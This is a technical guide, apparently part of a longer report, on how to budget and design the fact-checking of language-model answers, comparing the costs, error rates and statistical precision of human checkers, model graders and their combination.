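| Shaib and colleagues | 2023 | Two summaries of one medical article, or one summary of several | 15 to 20 minutes, or 10 to 15 | About $8 per item |
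| Chiang and Lee | 2024 | Biography with about 21 claims, Wikipedia pages supplied | 3 to 5 minutes | $2 per answer, or 10 cents per claim |
| Joseph and colleagues | 2025 | One medical claim, ten abstracts supplied | 20 minutes | $14 per judgement |
| Niwa and colleagues | 2026 | One claim, up to ten web pages supplied | 3 minutes | $2.50 per judgement, $7.50 per claim with three checkers, about $86 per answer |
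| Huang and colleagues | 2026 | One claim from a research report, over several rounds | At least 39 minutes | About $19 per claim |

Some of these figures are calculated. The time for Min and colleagues is the $4 divided by their hourly rate of $15 to $25. The $8 is a total of just over $3,700 divided by 450 judgements, assuming the total covers both kinds of summary. The last row comes from dividing more than 400 hours, at about $30 an hour, by 621 claims. Those hours include several reviews of the same claims, so a single judgement took less time.

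The price of a judgement also leaves out much of the work around it. Joseph and colleagues' experts made 100 judgements of about 20 minutes each, which would cost $733 to $1,167 at their wages of $22 to $35 an hour. The study cost $1,432. Four hours of group meetings could explain the difference, since paying five people to attend would cost $440 to $700. Hiring took four weeks, during which the researchers received 117 proposals, gave 19 candidates a sample task, interviewed a shortlist of seven and hired five. Min and colleagues gave every worker a two-hour test.

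### Why one judgement costs twenty times another

Min and colleagues paid about 12 cents for one person to judge one claim, while Niwa and colleagues, in a Japanese study, paid $2.50, about 21 times as much. Most of the difference comes from time. If Min and colleagues' checkers earned $20 an hour, they spent around 21 seconds on a claim, whereas checkers in the Japanese study spent three minutes, eight or nine times as long. The rest comes from the hourly rate, which was about $50 in the Japanese study, or about 2.5 times as high.

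The checkers who took 21 seconds had one known source, the person's Wikipedia page, which they could use for most of the claims in the biography. Chiang and Lee's checkers, who also received the right pages, were faster, at 9 to 14 seconds per claim. Niwa and colleagues' checkers had to look through several web pages for each claim, record their evidence and label the claim's importance. Niwa and colleagues don't report how much of the three minutes went to reading and how much to recording.

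The $50 is what a professional annotation company charged, which presumably covers management and a profit margin on top of the checkers' pay. Researchers who hire freelancers directly do the managing themselves and rarely count their own hours, so the costs they report are too low.

A cheap check can also give a different answer from a more expensive one. Min and colleagues took 30 claims about little-known people, none of them supported by Wikipedia, and searched the rest of the web. They found support for three. For biographies, an error of that size may be acceptable when the check costs a twentieth as much, but the error would be larger for subjects that Wikipedia covers badly.

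Spending more doesn't guarantee a verdict. In the last round of Joseph and colleagues' study, the expert found no relevant abstract for 20 of 25 judgements. At $14 per judgement, each one that had any evidence cost about $72. Many of the claims were too vague to test in a trial, or were about something nobody would run a trial on. The researchers had already tried to filter out such claims with a language model, without much success. A short pilot with one expert would probably have exposed the problem for a few hundred dollars.

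### One check or three

Suppose an evaluator can pay for 60 hours of checking. If each judgement takes three minutes, that covers 1,200 judgements, which would cost $3,000 at Niwa and colleagues' price. The evaluator could have one person check each of 1,200 claims, or three people check each of 400.

The table again assumes that 10% of the claims are false, and that each checker catches 60% of the false claims and wrongly flags 3% of the true ones. The last column gives the 95% margin of error after correcting for the checkers' error rates, assuming the evaluator knows them.

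| Design | Share of claims flagged | Margin after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 claims, one checker each | 8.7% | ±2.8 points |
| 400 claims, two of three must agree | 6.7% | ±3.8 points |
| 400 claims, one flag is enough | 17.2% | ±4.4 points |
| 400 claims, perfect verdicts | 10.0% | ±2.9 points |

Checking more claims once each gives the most precise estimate. It is slightly more precise than even perfect verdicts on a third as many claims, because 400 claims are a small sample however well people check them. This holds only if the evaluator has measured the checkers' error rates on each model's answers, since single judgements don't reveal what the checkers missed.

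Most of the studies in the table of costs spend most of their money on new material and have more than one person judge only part of it, to measure agreement. Liu and colleagues had one person judge each answer, and three people judge a random sample of 250. Min and colleagues, and Chiang and Lee, had a second person judge a tenth of their material.

Three checkers make more sense when the individual verdicts matter. Niwa and colleagues were building a dataset for others to use in testing fact-checking software, so a wrong label would mislead the dataset's users. A wrong verdict on an answer that a hospital is about to publish could likewise mislead its readers.

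A compromise for comparing models is to check only some claims twice, which takes fewer judgements. One person checks each of 1,000 claims, which at the error rates above produces about 87 flags. A second person reviews all 87, and the remaining 113 judgements go to a random sample of the claims the first person passed. About 4% of the passed claims will be false, so the sample should contain around five. That is too few to measure the miss rate well, but enough for the evaluator to notice if it is very high.

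### Few answers or many

The evaluator must also decide how many answers the 1,200 claims should come from. Checking all 30 claims in each of 40 answers takes the same number of judgements as checking 6 claims in each of 200 answers, but the evaluator learns much more about the model from the second plan.

The reason is that errors cluster. A model that knows little about a subject will get several things wrong in the same answer, so after a checker has found four false claims in a biography, a fifth adds little news about the model in general. The formula that discounts repeated answers to one question therefore also applies to claims from one answer. The number it divides by is called the *design effect*:

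1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

*m* is the number of claims checked per answer, and *r* is the correlation between claims in the same answer. When *r* is 0, finding one false claim doesn't help predict whether the others are false, and when *r* is 1, every answer is either entirely true or entirely false. The table shows how many independent claims would give as much information as each plan.

| Correlation *r* | 40 answers, 30 claims each | 200 answers, 6 claims each |
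|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 0.05 | 490 | 960 |
| 0.2 | 176 | 600 |
| 0.5 | 77 | 343 |

With an *r* of 0.2, the design effect is 6.8 for the 40 answers and 2 for the 200. If 10% of claims are false, the margins of error are about ±4.4 and ±2.4 points, even with perfect checkers.

How large *r* is depends on the questions. Min and colleagues don't report it, but they found that ChatGPT's factual precision fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure. The correlation is the variance of the answers' precision divided by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average precision. If precision had fallen in even steps across their five groups (80%, 64%, 48%, 32% and 16%), the differences between groups alone would give a correlation of 0.0512 / 0.2496, or about 0.2. The real steps can't have been even, because ChatGPT's average was 58%, not 48%. The questions people ordinarily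 ask probably vary less than a list chosen to run from famous to obscure.

A pilot gives a better estimate of *r*. Suppose checkers judge six claims in each of 50 answers, and 90% of the claims are true. If errors did not cluster within answers, the variance between the answers' scores would be about 0.09 / 6, or 0.015. If the evaluator observes 0.030 instead, the design effect is 0.030 / 0.015, or 2, and *r* is (2 − 1) / 5, or 0.2.

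A program should draw the six claims at random from the whole answer. Min and colleagues found that all three models they tested made more errors later in a biography, so checking only the first six claims would make the models look more accurate than they are. If every answer contributes six claims regardless of length, the result is the average precision per answer. An evaluator who wants the share of all claims that are true has to give longer answers more weight.

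Giving every model the same questions helps too. A hard question then lowers all the scores, so part of the clustering effect cancels out when the evaluator compares them. Using the same questions also let Min and colleagues save time by having each worker check all three models' biographies of the same person in one task.

### The time it takes to read an answer

The comparison so far treats answers as free, but somebody has to read each one and correct its list of claims. If that takes six minutes per answer, and each claim still takes three, 60 hours buys the following, with an *r* of 0.2:

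| Claims checked per answer | Answers | Claims | Equivalent independent claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 3 | 240 | 720 | 514 |
| 6 | 150 | 900 | 450 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 357 |
| 30 | 37 | 1,110 | 163 |

Checking a single claim per answer now wastes time on reading. The best number is roughly:

*m* = √( (*R* / *t*) × (1 − *r*) / *r* )

*R* is the time to read an answer and *t* is the time to check a claim. Here the formula gives √(2 × 4), or about 2.8 claims per answer. If *r* were only 0.05, the best number of claims would be about six. The evaluator rarely knows *r* in advance, but checking three to six claims per answer loses little precision in either case.

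These figures are slightly pessimistic if the three minutes come from Niwa and colleagues, whose average already includes time spent reading the question and the answer. But their answers had about 11 claims each. With only three claims per answer, the reading time would be spread over fewer judgements, so the average would be higher.

If checkers also judge every vital claim, the random sample comes from the remaining claims, and the estimate for the whole answer becomes somewhat less precise.

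Judgments also cluster by checker, because each checker has habits. If a typical checker's flag rate is 3 percentage points above or below the average checker's, and two people do all the work, the overall rate will typically be off by about 2 points, however many claims they judge. Hiring more checkers reduces this error but uses more hours on training. If each takes a two-hour test, six checkers would use 12 of the 60 hours before judging any claims. If the aim is to compare models, it takes less time to give each checker an equal share of every model's answers, so that a strict checker is equally strict with all the models.

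### Time limits

A time limit makes costs predictable, but it also affects how many errors people find. In *GENAUDIT*, Krishna, Ramprasad and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to find errors planted in a summary of a news article. They set the limit because they thought performance might keep improving with more time. The four participants were the best of 23 applicants and had the article beside the summary. Without help from software, they found 62% of the errors.

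We don't know how many they would have found in six minutes, because Krishna and colleagues did not vary the limit. None of the studies in the table of costs varied time or pay on the same task. Comparing across studies doesn't help, since a medical expert who takes 20 minutes and a freelancer who takes 20 seconds are doing different work.

The evaluator can calculate how much better slower checking would have to be. The table shows how many claims are needed from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 15% false claims at the 5% significance level. It assumes independent claims and a 3% false-alarm rate, and the catch rates are invented.

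| Minutes per claim | False claims caught | Claims per model | Hours per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21% | 9,640 | 482 |
| 6 | 40% | 3,230 | 323 |
| 3 | 60% | 1,750 | 88 |
| 6 | 80% | 1,160 | 116 |

If a team catches only a fifth of the errors, as Cecil and Freedman's medical annotators did, doubling the time per claim is worthwhile if it doubles the catch rate. A team that already catches 60% would do better to check more claims at its current pace, even if doubling the time would raise its catch rate to 80%. Slower checking would still limit how much larger a share of errors that team could miss in a confident model's output than in a rival's.

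An evaluator can test whether more time helps checkers catch false claims by mixing in claims with known answers and randomly assigning each a limit of three or six minutes. Detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 78% takes about 100 false claims at each limit, or 15 hours of work, plus some true claims so that checkers can't score well by flagging everything. That is too much for a 60-hour project but sensible for one that will run all year.

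A two-stage time limit helps keep checkers from marking a claim "not enough information" just because they ran out of time. Checkers get three minutes per claim, and if they can't decide, they mark it "out of time". Those claims then get ten more minutes. If 15% of claims run out of time, checking 800 claims takes 60 hours, with 2,400 minutes for the first stage and 1,200 for the second. Allowing 13 minutes for every claim could take 173 hours. The evaluator can also count the "out of time" labels to see how often the limit decided the verdict.

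Limits on daily working hours also matter. *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), in which annotators looked for contradictions between peer reviews, capped the work at six hours a day to reduce fatigue. The task required the kind of attention that fact-checking does, and each pair of reviews took 30 to 40 minutes. Also to reduce fatigue, Huang and colleagues built an interface that let people save their work and return to it.

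### Paying by the item or by the hour

Chiang and Lee paid $2 for each biography. A checker who finished in three minutes earned $40 an hour, and one who took five minutes earned $24. Someone who spent ten minutes reading the Wikipedia pages properly would have earned $12. Under any fixed price per item, checkers earn less per hour when they take extra time to be careful.

Paying more for work that takes longer reduces the incentive to hurry. Liu and colleagues paid $1.00 for answers with citations and $0.38 for those without, since a citation gives the checker a page to read. But an answer with one citation still paid as much as an answer with ten. *ReportLogic* (2026) paid about $28 for each comparison of two long research reports, though it studied the reports' logic and not their facts. That price allowed annotators to take care, but they would still have earned more per hour by hurrying.

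*When Reviews Disagree* paid its annotators by the hour because the reviews varied so much in length and difficulty. Hourly pay also seems the better default for fact-checking, since one claim may take 20 seconds and the next half an hour, and the slow claims are often the ones a hurried checker gets wrong. Under hourly pay, the evaluator bears the risk that somebody works slowly, but can manage it by looking at each person's throughput over a few days.

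Checkers paid by the hour may not read what they check, so hourly pay works best with a condition like the one Huang and colleagues used, in which checkers had to pass a hidden test to receive full pay. Such a test should contain equal numbers of true and false claims, or the evaluator should average the scores on the two kinds, so that a checker who marks every claim as unsupported scores only 50%.

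How checkers are paid can also affect their verdicts. "Not enough information" is the easiest label to give without doing the work, because checkers don't have to copy a passage to support it. Checkers paid per item should therefore have to list the pages they looked at before choosing it. Niwa and colleagues' recording form has a field for a page that did not settle the claim, which would work for this.

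### Stopping at the first serious error

If a serious error caps an answer's score, a checker may want to stop at the first one. Suppose an answer has 30 claims, each with a 10% chance of being seriously wrong. A checker who takes them in random order will stop after fewer than ten claims on average, which saves about two thirds of the work.

The results no longer measure the model's accuracy, though. An answer whose third claim is false counts as one-third false, because nobody checked the other 27 claims. Across many such answers, the average share of false claims appears to be about 25% when it is actually 10%.

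Pooling all the checked claims avoids that error but can introduce the opposite one. Suppose half of a model's answers are perfect and 20% of the claims in the other half are false, so 10% are false overall. If checkers read all 30 claims in each good answer but only about five in each bad one, the pooled share of false claims is about 2.9%.

False alarms also do more damage when one flagged claim fails the whole answer. If a checker wrongly flags 3% of true claims, an answer with 30 true claims has a 60% chance of failing. Checkers who are paid per answer can earn their money fastest by flagging the first claim and stopping there.

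Stopping early is reasonable when the evaluator only needs to know whether each answer passes or fails. Checkers should then start with the vital claims, and a second person should confirm any error before the first moves on. With five vital claims, the chance of a false alarm on a perfect answer is 14%, which leaves the second person a manageable number of reviews. The evaluator can then report the share of answers that failed, but not the models' factual precision.

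### A plan for 60 hours

Here is one way to spend the 60 hours on a comparison of two models, using 60 questions and an answer from each model to every question:

| Work | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Two-hour test for three checkers | 360 |
| Reading 120 answers and correcting the lists of claims | 720 |
| Checking 600 claims, five from each answer | 1,800 |
| Second review of 80 flagged claims | 240 |
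| Second review of 100 randomly chosen claims that passed | 300 |
| Ten more minutes for 18 claims that ran out of time | 180 |
| Total | 3,600 |

First checks take only half of the time. Each model has 300 checked claims, which give about as much information as 167 independent claims if *r* is 0.2. If the checkers catch 60% of false claims and the second review removes every false alarm, the plan has an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model with 10% false claims and one with about 26%. Using the same questions for both models should make the comparison somewhat more sensitive.

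Telling 10% from 15% would take about seven times as many claims. A team with 60 hours can therefore identify a model that is much less accurate than another, but it shouldn't expect to rank two models with similar accuracy.

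## Using language models to share the checking

Checking a claim involves searching, reading, comparing and recording, and an evaluator can delegate any of these jobs to a language model. The model may only find evidence, or it may also highlight or summarise the evidence, or propose errors for a person to confirm. The evaluator delegates the most when the model gives the verdict itself, as a *model grader*.

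### Finding the evidence

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged whether an AI tool had extracted data correctly from documents. They worked from the full source text, from passages retrieved by a program, or from a language model's explanation. They judged about as well with the retrieved passages as with the full text, and took less time. Explanations were also quick to use, but participants who read them were less likely to notice errors. A tool for checkers should therefore supply passages without explanations.

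The passages must be long enough to settle the claim. *FASTFACT* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) criticises automatic checkers that read only the snippets on a search results page. These snippets averaged 24 words and often broke off mid-sentence, while the pages behind them averaged about 7,050 words. The FASTFACT system downloads whole pages and picks out the relevant parts. Human checkers also need relevant passages taken from the full page, plus a link to the page so that they can read further.

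A checker who receives a neat set of passages may not consider what the search missed. Having the model run a second search for evidence against the claim reduces this risk and costs only a few cents.

### Highlighting and summarising it

In the GENAUDIT study of three-minute checks, Krishna and colleagues also tested software that highlighted evidence in the article and suggested edits to the summary. The four checkers found 79% of the wrong words in the 48 news summaries they checked with this help, compared with 62% in the 48 they checked without it.

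The study doesn't separate the effect of the highlighting from that of the suggested edits. In another test on news summaries, the software alone marked 55% of the wrong words. If it did as well here, and its misses were unrelated to the checkers' misses, the software and the checkers together would find about 83%. The edits could therefore explain the whole gain. Across three kinds of document, the highlighted text gave enough evidence to judge 86% of sentences, so a checker who read only that text would lack some of the evidence needed for the other 14%.

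Summaries save more reading but leave out more of the evidence. *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (Roitero, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 120 statements from PolitiFact. One group of 100 crowdworkers could open full web pages, and another 100 could open summaries written by a small Llama model. Five people in each group rated each statement on PolitiFact's six-level scale.

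| | Full pages | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings that matched PolitiFact's | 31% | 31% |
| Match after a majority vote | 42% | 38% |
| Average time per rating | 142 seconds | 123 seconds |

With summaries, workers could do about 15% more ratings in the same time, and neither difference in accuracy was statistically significant. But this is weak evidence that summaries are harmless. With 600 ratings per group, the true difference in individual accuracy could be 5 points either way. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. About 85% of workers in both groups opened only one page per statement, so shortening the evidence could do little harm to their accuracy. Workers with summaries agreed with each other more but were no more accurate.

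### Proposing errors for people to confirm

A model can also read everything and pass on only the claims it flags as doubtful. Cecil and Freedman used GPT-5 this way to choose sections for adjudication. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a cheaper method on peer reviews, where comments may misstate what the reviewed paper says.

In one example, a reviewer complained that a paper had tested only Gopher, which is not public, but the paper also reported results for OPT-6B, which is public. PremiseCheck first has a language model rewrite the comment as one to six explicit statements, without seeing the paper. A *decision model*, which returns a probability instead of text, then checks each statement against the paper. The comment's score is the lowest of these probabilities.

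Song and colleagues simulated the flagging on 6,466 comments about language-technology papers. Of these comments, 4.8% contained a factual error. Errors were two to three times as common among the 5% of comments that PremiseCheck scored as most suspicious as among comments picked at random. Only about 10% to 14% of the flags were therefore right, and the flags caught a similar share of all the errors. The flags are worth reading because each takes little time, but unflagged comments don't count as checked.

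Lowering the threshold for a flag catches more errors but also flags more correct words. When Krishna and colleagues adjusted GENAUDIT to flag 60% of wrong words instead of 40%, the share of its flags that were right fell from 95% to 40%.

### When people accept a wrong verdict

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI predictions. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) looked for it among 80 crowdworkers who checked claims with a search engine or a language model's verdict and explanation. The workers relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. The model is old, but the result matches the more recent finding about explanations in *To Believe or Not To Believe*.

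Some people trust models too little. *The Decision to Verify* cites a study in which users hesitated to accept a model's predictions even when the model was much more accurate than people.

A person who relies too much on a model can add almost nothing to its checking, even if the two together still catch most errors. Suppose a model flags 75 of 100 false claims, and a person working alone would catch 60% of any set of false claims. If the person confirms all 75 flags and judges the other 25 claims independently, the two together catch 90. If the model's approval makes the person less careful, and they catch only 20% of those 25, the total is 80. The evaluator has then paid someone to review every claim and caught only five more errors than the model would have alone. In an extreme case, the PhD students in *DeepFact* corrected none of the mistakes that the model had also made.

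As with adjudicators, the simplest protection is to have checkers record a verdict before they see the model's. If that takes too long, the evaluator can show them the passages and hide the verdict. To measure how much the model's verdict influences checkers, the evaluator can mix in known false claims that the model has passed, show its verdict to half of the checkers, and compare how many false claims each half catches.

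### Verdicts from a model alone

FASTFACT automates the entire check. A language model extracts the claims and immediately judges those it is confident about. For the rest, it searches the web and judges each claim against the pages it finds. Skipping searches saves money, but an evaluator should require a search for any claim whose truth can change, because the model may be confident in an outdated answer.

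Wan and colleagues tested the system on 400 long answers from five existing benchmarks. Annotators left about 87% of its claims unchanged, but had to add about two missing claims per answer. Their verdicts matched the system's 93% of the time when every verdict other than "supported" or "irrelevant" counted as one category. The overall scores, which combine factual precision with the number of supported claims, were also close:

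| Answers | Score from people | Score from FASTFACT |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Open questions, advice and essays | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| All 400 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The match in the last row is near-perfect partly because errors cancel out, as the system was too generous with biographies and too strict with open-ended answers. For the open-ended answers, the verdicts agreed 96% of the time, so the gap probably comes mostly from how the system split the text into claims. An evaluator should compare a model grader with people on the kind of answer being tested, because an average over several kinds can hide large errors.

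Hobbs and Hinson give more recent figures for a narrower task, deciding whether a supplied document supports a claim. Their product, GauntletScore, combines two decision models with a general-purpose model. On 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, it passed 82% of the supported claims and caught 77% of the unsupported ones, averaged over the datasets. The average of these two rates, 79.5%, matched the best published system in November 2026. One of its decision models alone passed 89% and caught 67%. Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore, but they froze it before the test and published its verdict on every claim.

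Some of the apparent mistakes are probably wrong labels in the datasets. Even so, out of 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, such a system would flag about 77 false claims and 163 true ones, so two in three flags would be wrong. Reviewing the 240 flagged claims by hand would still take far less work than checking all 1,000. If the reviewers made no mistakes, the evaluation would miss 23 false claims, while a person who checked every claim and caught 60% of the false ones would miss 40.

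Claims that the system classifies with high confidence may not need review. When both decision models classified a claim as supported with high confidence, they were right 98.7% of the time, but this covered only a fifth of the claims.

Any accuracy figure should also come with a count of the claims that received no verdict. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages that fact-checking organisations had rated. GPT-4o was 73% accurate but declined to classify 43% of the claims. If the 73% covers only the claims it classified, GPT-4o correctly classified about 42% of all the claims.

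### Where model graders fail

Niwa and colleagues used their Japanese dataset to find out what makes the task hard for models. They gave six models the same 1,738 claims with different amounts of help. The table shows four of the six. The score (macro-F1) averages performance over the three verdicts, so a model can't do well just by labeling every claim "supported". Random guessing scores 0.31.

| Model | No evidence | The deciding passage | One page containing it | Excerpts from up to ten pages |
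|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The small open models in the last two rows came fairly close to the commercial ones when they were given the deciding passage, but fell behind when they had to find it. The last column is still easier than real work. Whenever the human checkers had cited a page, the excerpts included the passage they had relied on, which a grader that runs its own searches may never retrieve.

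All six models were also less accurate on vital claims, which answer the question directly, than on supplementary ones, by 4 to 12 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant for three of them. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 75%, but its accuracy on vital claims was 67%, below GPT-5.1's 71%. The mix of true and false claims was nearly the same in both groups, so it doesn't explain the gap. People who can check only some of the claims should start with the vital ones, where the models are weakest.

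Small models can also treat the answer being checked as evidence for its own claims. When Niwa and colleagues added the question and the full answer to the prompt, the share of claims that LLM-jp-4 marked as supported rose from 54% to 93%, even though the model had the passage that settled each claim and an instruction to judge only the claim. The share changed much less for the commercial models.

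### What machine checking costs

In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models write false or misleading news articles, then an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 check them on the web. Writing an article cost 1.45 cents on average, and checking it cost about 18 cents, roughly 12 times as much. For the two cheapest models, Qwen3.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast, checking cost 147 and 169 times as much as writing.

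These ratios depend more on the price of writing than on the price of checking, which stayed between 15 and 22 cents whichever model wrote the article. The 18 cents is more useful for budgeting. Nearly two thirds of it went to searches, which at 2.5 cents each comes to between four and five per article, so letting several claims share a search would save money. Min and colleagues paid people $4 to check a biography, about 22 times the 18 cents, although the two checks did not cover the same work.

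When the source is already at hand, the main cost is having a model read it. Song and colleagues list GPT-5.5 at $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, and the decision model Jev at about 4 cents per million read. Their results for the language-technology reviews show the cost per comment. Accuracy in these results is the chance that the system rates a wrong comment as more suspicious than a correct one, so guessing would score 50%.

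| Method | Cost per comment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 reads the paper for each comment | 2.17 cents | 63.2% |
| PremiseCheck, GPT-5.5 rewrites with reasoning | 1.11 cents | 63.0% |
| PremiseCheck, GPT-5.5 rewrites without reasoning | 0.53 cents | 63.1% |
| Jev alone | 0.05 cents | 49.9% |
| GPT-5.5 without reasoning, all comments of a review together | 0.17 cents | 67.8% |

PremiseCheck matched GPT-5.5 at half the price or less when each comment arrived separately. But checking the whole review at once, as in the last row, is both cheaper and more accurate, because the model reads the paper only once. Evaluators usually have finished answers, so they should try checking all of an answer's claims together before building anything more complicated. Niwa and colleagues' results suggest keeping claims separate if the grader is a small model.

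### Combining machine and human verdicts

At these prices, an evaluator can afford machine verdicts on thousands of claims and human verdicts on a few hundred. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the two. Machine verdicts on the large set give a first estimate, and the small set shows how far off the machine is on average. Survey statisticians have long used the same idea, calling it a difference estimator.

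Let *f* be the machine's verdict on a claim and *y* the human one, with 1 for false and 0 for any other verdict. The machine alone checks *N* claims, and both the machine and people check another *n*. The estimated share of false claims is:

(1/*N*) Σ *f* + (1/*n*) Σ (*y* − *f*)

The first sum runs over the large set and the second over the small one.

Suppose people check 500 claims and find 50 false. A language model checks the same claims and flags 35 of the 50 false ones and 5 of the 450 true ones. With 15 misses and 5 false alarms, its count is too low by 10 in 500, or 2 percentage points. The model then flags 8.3% of another 10,000 claims. Adding the 2 points gives a combined estimate that 10.3% of claims are false.

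The variance of this estimate is:

Var(*f*) / *N* + Var(*y* − *f*) / *n*

Here, that gives a 95% margin of error of ±1.8 points, compared with ±2.6 for the 500 human verdicts alone. To match it, people would have to check about 1,040 claims, and the extra 540 judgements would cost $1,350 at the $2.50 each that Niwa and colleagues paid. The 10,500 machine verdicts would cost $420 at 4 cents each, which is roughly the *VEX-Bench* agent's cost per search, including the reading.

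The method saves human labour only if Var(*y* − *f*) is smaller than Var(*y*) by enough to offset the Var(*f*) / *N* term. When a share *p* of claims is false, Var(*y*) is *p*(1 − *p*), or 9% if *p* is 10%. Var(*y* − *f*) is the share of claims on which the machine and people disagree, minus the square of the average difference between their verdicts. As a rule of thumb, the machine must therefore disagree with people on fewer than about 9% of claims, and in the example it disagrees on 4%. If only 2% of claims are false, the limit falls to about 2%, which few graders are likely to meet.

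A system with GauntletScore's average error rates would fail this test. If 10% of claims were false, it would disagree with people on about 19% of claims, mostly by marking true claims as false. Adding its verdicts would widen the margin of error from ±2.6 to ±3.7 points, the same effect as discarding half of the human checks.

The remedy is to multiply the machine's verdicts by a weight *w*, in both parts of the formula:

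(*w*/*N*) Σ *f* + (1/*n*) Σ (*y* − *wf*)

The best weight is Cov(*y*, *f*) / (Var(*f*) × (1 + *n*/*N*)), which the evaluator estimates from the small set. A machine whose verdicts are unrelated to the human ones gets a weight of zero, so the estimate uses only the human verdicts. The table compares the two machines, again with 500 human-checked claims, 10,000 machine-checked ones and 10% of claims false.

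| Machine | Margin without a weight | Best weight | Margin with it | Human-only claims needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 70%, flags 1% of true claims | ±1.8 | 0.80 | ±1.8 | About 1,100 |
| Catches 77%, flags 18% of true claims | ±3.7 | 0.28 | ±2.4 | About 600 |

The second machine catches more errors but saves far less work. For estimating how often a model is wrong, a low false alarm rate matters more than catching a few extra errors. Catching those extra errors can matter more when the aim is to find errors in particular answers and people review every flag.

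All these margins assume that claims are independent. If errors cluster within answers, the evaluator should draw whole answers at random and let *f* and *y* stand for the share of false claims in each answer. The small set must be a random sample of the same material as the large one. Each model under test needs its own small set, just as it needs its own sample for measuring human checkers' error rates.

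People must also check the small set without seeing the machine's verdicts. If they copy its mistakes, *y* − *f* shrinks, and the evaluator reports a narrow margin around a wrong number. Even when they work independently, the method can only bring the estimate into line with human verdicts, so if people miss 40% of false claims, the combined estimate will leave those claims out too. An evaluator who needs fewer human verdicts can use some of the effort saved to have each claim in the small set checked a second time and adjudicated.
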